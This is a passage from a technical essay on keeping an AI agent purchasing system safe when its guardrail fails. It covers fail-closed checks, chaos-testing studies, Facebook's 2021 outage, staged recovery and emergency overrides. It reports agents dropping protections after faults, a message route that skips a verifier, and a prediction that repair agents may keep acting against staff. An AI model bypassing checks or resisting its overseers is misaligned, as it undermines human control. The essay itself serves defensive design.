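The faulty scanner would have passed both tests in the first row and failed both in the second. So the way to catch this fault is to remove something the helper needs, try to commit a fake password, and check that the scanner blocks the commit. The top-right test would also have exposed the fault if the writer had run it with all three copies of Python.

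In the rebuilt scanner, the helper ends its output with a marker showing that it finished. If the marker is missing, the scanner treats the helper as broken and blocks the commit. An empty list with the marker means there is nothing to look for. A health check also runs at the start of each working day, so a silent failure should last a day at most.

The purchasing company's policy engine could make the same mistake if it reads the list of removed suppliers from a database and treats a failed query as an empty list. The company's engineers should test for this by cutting off the database and trying to order from a removed supplier. On the live system, the load balancer's regular test orders need to include harmful ones, because a guardrail that approved everything would pass every test that used a harmless order.

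A check can also keep running on old rules. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers withdrew a permission but blocked the update to one of two policy engines. The updated engine denied all 113 of its calls, while the other allowed all 112 of its own, and every one went through. The company can test for this by removing a supplier while one worker's machine is cut off from policy updates, then checking that the worker stops when its local copy expires after four hours.

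### Published tests of agent systems

*Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering*, a doctoral research plan from May 2025, called deliberate failure testing of LLM-based multi-agent systems "largely unexplored". Several teams have since published tests, but none seems to have removed a shared checking service from a group of agents and counted how many stopped. In the closest experiment, Zhou and colleagues overloaded a guardrail shared by a coordinator and four workers, but the guardrail still responded eventually.

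*When Messages Go Wrong*, by a different team, covers more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks. The researchers delayed, damaged or removed messages between agents, and 80.2% of the runs in which a fault took effect failed. In one set of tasks, every run failed when the message carrying a worker's evidence to the next agent was lost and there was only one path. With a second path, at least 94.4% of runs succeeded.

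The second path went straight from the worker to the agent making the final decision, skipping the agent that verified the evidence. If the verifier were a safety check, that path would bypass it. The purchasing company could likewise raise its completion rate by letting orders go to suppliers whenever the guardrail didn't respond, so it shouldn't judge a test by completed tasks alone.

Ma and colleagues found the same problem with single agents. Across 756 runs with seven models, mostly older ones, agents dropped a protection after a fault in 50 cases and still finished the task in 39 of them. The researchers then put a gate outside the agent to block unprotected actions. There were no lapses in 576 runs with the gate and 97 in the 288 runs without it. This is expected, because a gate that covers every route should prevent lapses by design. A more useful result is that one model completed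 9 of 35 tasks when the gate only refused, but 21 of 33 when the refusal came with guidance on permitted alternatives. When the purchasing guardrail is down, the message to a worker should therefore include what the worker may still do.

Other tests cover failures of the model itself. AgentChaos, a 2026 testing tool, imitates faults in the connection to a model provider. In tests of 65 fault settings on five agent systems with four models, success rates fell by up to about 50 percentage points. *MAS-FIRE* (2026) reports that designs in which agents loop back over their work neutralised over 40% of the faults that made straight-line designs collapse. These results could help the company choose a layout for its workers, but it will have to run its own tests to measure the effect of losing a guardrail.

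### Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021

In 2021, Facebook's engineers lost the tools they needed to repair the company's network because the tools depended on that network. According to the account Facebook published the day after the outage (Facebook, 2021), a command issued during routine maintenance to assess capacity cut every connection between the company's data centres. An auditing tool should have stopped the command, but it had a bug.

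Facebook's smaller facilities ran the servers that other computers use to look up the company's internet addresses. Facebook had programmed these servers to withdraw from service if they couldn't reach its data centres, since that normally indicates an unhealthy connection. This rule is sensible when one facility has a fault. But when the whole network went down, the servers at every facility withdrew and became unreachable, even though they were still running.

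Facebook's engineers lost both their normal route into the data centres and the separate network meant for emergencies. Many of their repair tools also failed because they relied on the same address servers. Facebook sent engineers to the buildings, where security measures against intruders slowed their work. The outage lasted more than six hours, according to Uptime Institute's *Too big to fail*.

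Communications of the ACM noted that the exact command, tool and bug remain uncertain, and Facebook declined to add to its account, so outsiders can't tell whether a simple test of the auditing tool would have found the bug. Tracing what each repair tool needed could have revealed the shared dependency even if no one knew about the bug.

Facebook restored its services gradually because power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return could have put equipment at risk or caused new crashes. In its "storm" drills, the company takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. It credits these drills for a restart without further system-wide failures, although it had never simulated the loss of the entire network.

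### Recovering in order

The purchasing company has to restore the failed check first, by a route that doesn't need the check's approval. For the guardrail, that route is the one fixed restart command in the decision table. The engineers also need a login that works without the identity service, and a copy of the instructions outside the company's cloud region. sysdesign-wiki's *Dependency on self* describes a similar weakness that Cloudflare recognised in its own network. Cloudflare protects its infrastructure with its own security products, so an outage of those products can cut off the engineers who would fix them. The restored guardrail should give correct verdicts on several harmless and several harmful test orders before any worker uses it.

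The repair agent should try the restart once and then call an engineer. Hochstein (2026) predicts in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that agents will someday make a complicated outage worse before people get involved, and that staff may have to fight agents that keep trying to fix it. Ordinary automation has already done similar damage. Facebook's *More details on today's outage* (2010) attributes a two-and-a-half-hour outage to a system meant to find and replace invalid settings.

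Next, the company releases abandoned locks. A lock is safe to release if its worker crashed or returned the task before sending anything to a supplier or the bank. If a payment may have gone out, the lock on that invoice should stay until someone confirms whether it did, or another worker could pay the invoice again.

The waiting orders then need checking against current prices, stock and deadlines, as do any unused approvals the guardrail gave before the halt. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a controller that compares each approval with the current facts just before the action, since permission to buy bolts can remain valid after the reason for a particular order has gone.

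To prevent duplicates, the company gives every order and payment a permanent reference number, and the supplier or bank ignores a second request with the same number. Engineers call this idempotency. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested it by crashing an agent's software and replaying its requests. The full design, which also recorded each action before sending it, repeated none of 200 actions, while each of three simpler designs repeated 117.

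Reference numbers alone don't show whether the first attempt worked. When Xu switched off the step that queries the receiving system, there were still no duplicates, but the outcome stayed unknown in all 100 cases where the crash came after the action was completed. The purchasing company should therefore check with the bank about every payment in doubt before resending it. If a supplier takes orders by email and can't look up a reference number, a buyer has to phone to find out whether the supplier received the order.

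The full design ran at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest one. It still handled three actions a second even on the slower of Xu's two machines, more than twice the 80 a minute that the purchasing workers produce. Xu's study is a preprint that tested one program against a simulated target, so the company would need to measure the speed of its own system.

Finally, the coordinator readmits the workers in stages. It might start ten for five minutes, then 20 for another five, then 25, which make about 100 calls a minute, the most that one guardrail can check. In the worst case, all 800 tasks from a ten-minute outage are waiting:

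- first five minutes: 80 tasks arrive each minute and ten workers finish 40, so the backlog grows to 1,000
- next five minutes: 20 workers finish 80 a minute, so it stays at 1,000
- after that: it falls by 20 a minute and takes another 50 minutes to clear

Recovery takes 60 minutes instead of 40, but a guardrail that fails again in the first few minutes will strand only ten workers, and the company avoids the kind of surge that prolonged Google Cloud's outage. The 75-minute pass mark leaves 15 minutes for the locks, the queue and the doubtful payments.

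### The emergency override

Some repairs will not be on any list prepared in advance. An emergency override is a restricted and logged way for authorised people to act without the normal check. The purchasing company's version could have these rules:

- Six named people may use it, and any two of them must agree each time. They carry physical security keys that work when the identity service is down.
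- Each use covers one repair, such as restarting a service or restoring a configuration file. It never covers payments or changes to a supplier's bank details.
- It expires after 30 minutes, and the same procedure applies to any extension.
- A separate company stores the log, which the six can't edit, and every use sends an immediate message to all of them and to the finance director.
- The six practise every three months, with the normal login switched off.

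An override that requires two people is another checking service that can be unavailable. If each person can be reached 70% of the time at night, independently of the others, a list of four gives a 91.6% chance of reaching at least two. A list of six gives 98.9%. A mobile network failure could make all six unreachable at once, so the company should agree on a second way to contact them.

Drills can reveal an expired key or a forgotten step while nothing is at stake. Cloudflare has its engineers practise their emergency procedures so they can use them under pressure, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Code Orange* (2026). It also drills a separate communications team, because customers hadn't always received clear updates on what engineers found during past outages.

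An override also gives attackers a way past the check. An attacker who obtains two keys can use it directly, and one who can't might cause an outage and then persuade two tired people that a harmful change is an urgent repair. Facebook defended a similar trade-off after its security measures slowed the repair of its outage. The company considered better daily protection worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

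Supporters of overrides reply that staff without one will improvise, perhaps by sharing an administrator's password or switching the guardrail off with no time limit and no record. The essay on the broken scanner describes a safer alternative. When the rebuilt scanner wrongly blocked the writer's own work, the writer could use a narrow, recorded exception instead of skipping the whole check. Exceptions are never allowed for passwords. The essay is one person's account, and it concerns false alarms rather than outages.

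Facebook's engineers could at least go to the buildings, but the purchasing company rents its servers, so without an override its staff might have to wait for the cloud provider to let them in. That justifies an override for repairs. It is a weaker reason to let the override approve purchases, because a buyer can already approve an urgent order by phone. If the six people need the override more than once or twice a year outside drills, the company should add the repairs they keep making to the list of commands it authorises in advance.
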